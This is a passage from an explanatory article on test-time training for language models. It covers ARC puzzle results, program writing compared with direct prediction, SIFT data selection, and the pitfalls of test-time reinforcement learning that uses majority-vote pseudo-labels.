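The share of solved puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1% with this procedure. Akyürek and colleagues call it transductive learning, but neither of the two usual senses fits well. The procedure updates the model on the labelled examples but not on the unlabelled test grid, and the model never subtracts an anchor from a new input.

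The results depended heavily on the practice problems. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out the rotations, flips and recolourings cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. Training on single pairs of grids, without other examples in the prompt, cut it by 38%. The rotations add information that the examples lack, namely the researchers' knowledge that rotating a puzzle usually rotates its answer.

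#### Did the model gain an ability?

Each adapter is used for only one puzzle, so solving a hundred puzzles does not make the model better at the next one. But training on a puzzle can lead the model to an answer it would not have given otherwise.

Results on ordinary text tasks suggest that test-time training both teaches a model new skills and helps it use those it already has. Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, with ten labelled examples of each. Average accuracy was 40.9% without examples, 50.5% with the examples in the prompt and 57.8% after test-time training. The largest gain was on a task about closing brackets in the right order. The model's original training data almost certainly included computer code with correctly nested brackets, so test-time training probably helped it recognize which familiar skill the task required. Accuracy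 fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps of calculation. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that their method suits regular patterns better than step-by-step computation, but they leave open why only some tasks benefit.

A model without pretraining gives a cleaner test because it has no earlier ability to reuse. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains for an hour and a half on the training and evaluation puzzles together, with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the original ARC puzzles, so it must have learned what it needed from the puzzles themselves. This resembles batch transduction, with puzzles in place of single inputs, because one puzzle can affect the answer to another.

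Vakde also points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles occurs in the training puzzles. ARC therefore mostly tests out-of-combination tasks, and success on it is weaker evidence that a method can handle tasks that need a concept no training puzzle contains.

### Writing down the rule or predicting the answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, use "transduction" in a third sense, to mean predicting a puzzle's output grid directly from the examples and the new input. They use "induction" to mean writing a program that reproduces the examples, then running it on the new input. To avoid confusion, we can call the first method direct prediction and the second program writing.

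Li and colleagues started from 160 puzzles for which people had written solutions and used language models to generate 400,000 variations. They trained one copy of a Llama model to predict answers directly and another to write programs. The shares of validation puzzles solved, with two attempts at each, were as follows:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 29.1% |
| Direct prediction, comparing answers across altered versions of the puzzle | 35.3% |
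| Direct prediction with test-time training | 39.3% |
| Direct prediction with both | 43.0% |
| Program writing, 20,000 programs per puzzle | 38.0% |
| Program writing, then direct prediction with both if no program fits | 56.8% |

The first four rows show the separate effects of two changes that Akyürek and colleagues made together. Test-time training alone added ten points, and comparing answers alone added six. Comparing answers leaves the model's weights unchanged, so those six points come from better use of what the model had already learned.

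Direct prediction and program writing solved largely different puzzles. Program writing did better at counting and at combining several operations, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. This division persisted when Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points. In theory it should disappear with unlimited training, because a large enough network could imitate any program, so the remaining difference reflects what each method learns easily with limited training.

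Programs also have the advantage that the system can check them against the examples. If none reproduces all the examples, the system can fall back on direct prediction. However, about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

Akyürek and colleagues later combined their test-time training with both of Li and colleagues' models and solved 61.9% of the puzzles, slightly more than the human average of 60.2%. The combination solved 47.5% of a hidden set. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries using only one of the two approaches scored around 40% that year, and that all the top entries combined them.

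Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system's knowledge comes from the 160 written solutions, and that it doesn't get better at learning by solving new puzzles. Once the first solutions had introduced the main concepts, adding more made little difference.

### How models solve these puzzles now

The original ARC puzzles are no longer hard for leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on them in November 2026, and 95.8% on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the 2026 competition, which allows only systems that run offline, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% a year earlier. Small models trained from scratch have also improved, and one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

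A system can score well on ARC-AGI-2 without updating a model's weights on each puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. This is program writing in Li and colleagues' sense, but with a far stronger model than they used.

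The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with interactive games that have no stated rules or goal. Frieder's agents try a few actions, note which rules they have confirmed or ruled out, and save useful scripts in files. They scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without any change to their weights on the test games. The agents have to learn each game's rules as they play, but they already had the ability to form and test guesses. Some of that ability came from earlier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

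The software around a model also affects how much of its ability it shows. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 100% with an adapter program that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the gain of about 30 points came entirely from making better use of what the model had already learned.

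These results show that language models can learn structurally new tasks from examples in a prompt, at least when those tasks are like ARC's, contrary to the earlier conclusion. They don't show whether models can learn tasks whose basic concepts are missing from their training. ARC Prize's organizers are preparing a fourth version of ARC, aimed at tasks that require new ideas.

### Choosing training data for a single question

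Unlike puzzles, most questions don't come with their own examples. A system can instead search a large store of text for related passages, train on them briefly and then answer. This follows Vapnik's advice to solve only the problem at hand. As with test-time training on images, it isn't batch transduction if the system discards each update.

Choosing the passages most similar to the question may select ones that repeat each other. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) proposes SIFT, which balances relevance against diversity by choosing the data that give the most information about the answer. The idea comes from Gaussian processes, statistical models in which the correlation between two answers shows how much knowing one tells us about the other.

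Suppose passages A and B are duplicates, each with a correlation of 0.8 with the answer. Passage C has a correlation of only 0.5 but is unrelated to A. If the passages contain no errors, A removes 0.8² = 64% of the uncertainty, measured as variance. B removes nothing further, while C removes another 0.5² = 25%. Training on the two most similar passages, A and B, therefore leaves 36% of the uncertainty, compared with 11% for A and C.

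#### Why specializing can help

If the chosen passages were already in the model's training data, the update adds no new facts. It can still help if the model is too small or too simple to be accurate on all inputs at once.

For example, suppose again that the distance an object slides is proportional to 1/mass² and that a 40-gram object slides 8 centimetres. The best straight line for objects of 20 to 40 grams predicts that a 30-gram object will slide 16 centimetres, but the true distance is 14.2. A line fitted only to objects of 28 to 32 grams predicts 14.3. The second line is more accurate, even though it uses only part of the same data, because it has to fit only a small stretch of the curve.

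Specializing can also help just outside the training range. The line fitted to the whole range predicts that a 45-gram object slides −0.4 centimetres, which is impossible. A line fitted only to objects of 38 to 40 grams predicts 5.8 centimetres, and the true value is 6.3. This works because the curve is nearly straight over a short distance, but the error grows further out. Choosing data well can't supply information about a region the store doesn't cover.

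In this example the model makes better use of information it already had. If the store contains documents that weren't in the original training data, the same procedure can also teach the model something new.

### Practising on unlabelled questions

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on the unlabelled test questions themselves, which makes it a form of batch transduction. It needs no labelled examples or store of related text. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) introduced the method for language models. The model produces many answers to each question. Each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

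Like the entropy-based adaptation of image classifiers, this makes a model more confident in the answers it already tends to give. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most common answer is right and appears half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and the right one appears 20% of the time. A single attempt is then right on 38% of the questions on average, and voting is right on 60%. If training only reinforced the most common answer to each question, accuracy would rise from 38% to 60% and stop there. The model would also lose the right answers it occasionally gave on the other 40 questions.

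A rise to 60% would reflect better use of an existing ability, because voting achieves the same without training. Zuo and colleagues report that models trained with their method scored higher than voting by the original model, and came close to models trained on the same questions with the true answers. Scoring higher than the original model's vote is possible only if practice on some questions improves the answers to others. This is the best evidence that the method teaches a model something, although the model may be learning to use its existing knowledge more reliably.

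#### When the most common answer is wrong

Later work concentrates on the questions where voting fails. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most common answer is often wrong on complex problems, and that rewarding only this answer discards the information in the others. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards, becomes more common in the next round, and so wins the vote by a larger margin.

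*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. One is chance, because the vote uses a limited number of attempts. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a majority vote over 15 attempts picks the wrong answer about 35% of the time. With 1,001 attempts, it does so less than 0.1% of the time.

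The other source is bias in the model itself. If the wrong answer has the 55% share, more attempts make it more likely to win the vote. Wang and colleagues conclude that this bias is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision, because the model's answers look the same whether the popular one is right or wrong. Their method therefore deals only with chance, making smaller updates when a vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

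*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a similarly cautious method. It rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also uses the votes to mark some answers as probably wrong. Neither precaution helps when a model is confidently and consistently mistaken, which is a particular danger on questions unlike any in its training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks answers with external tools before rewarding them. This can overturn a popular wrong answer, but only on questions that a tool can check.
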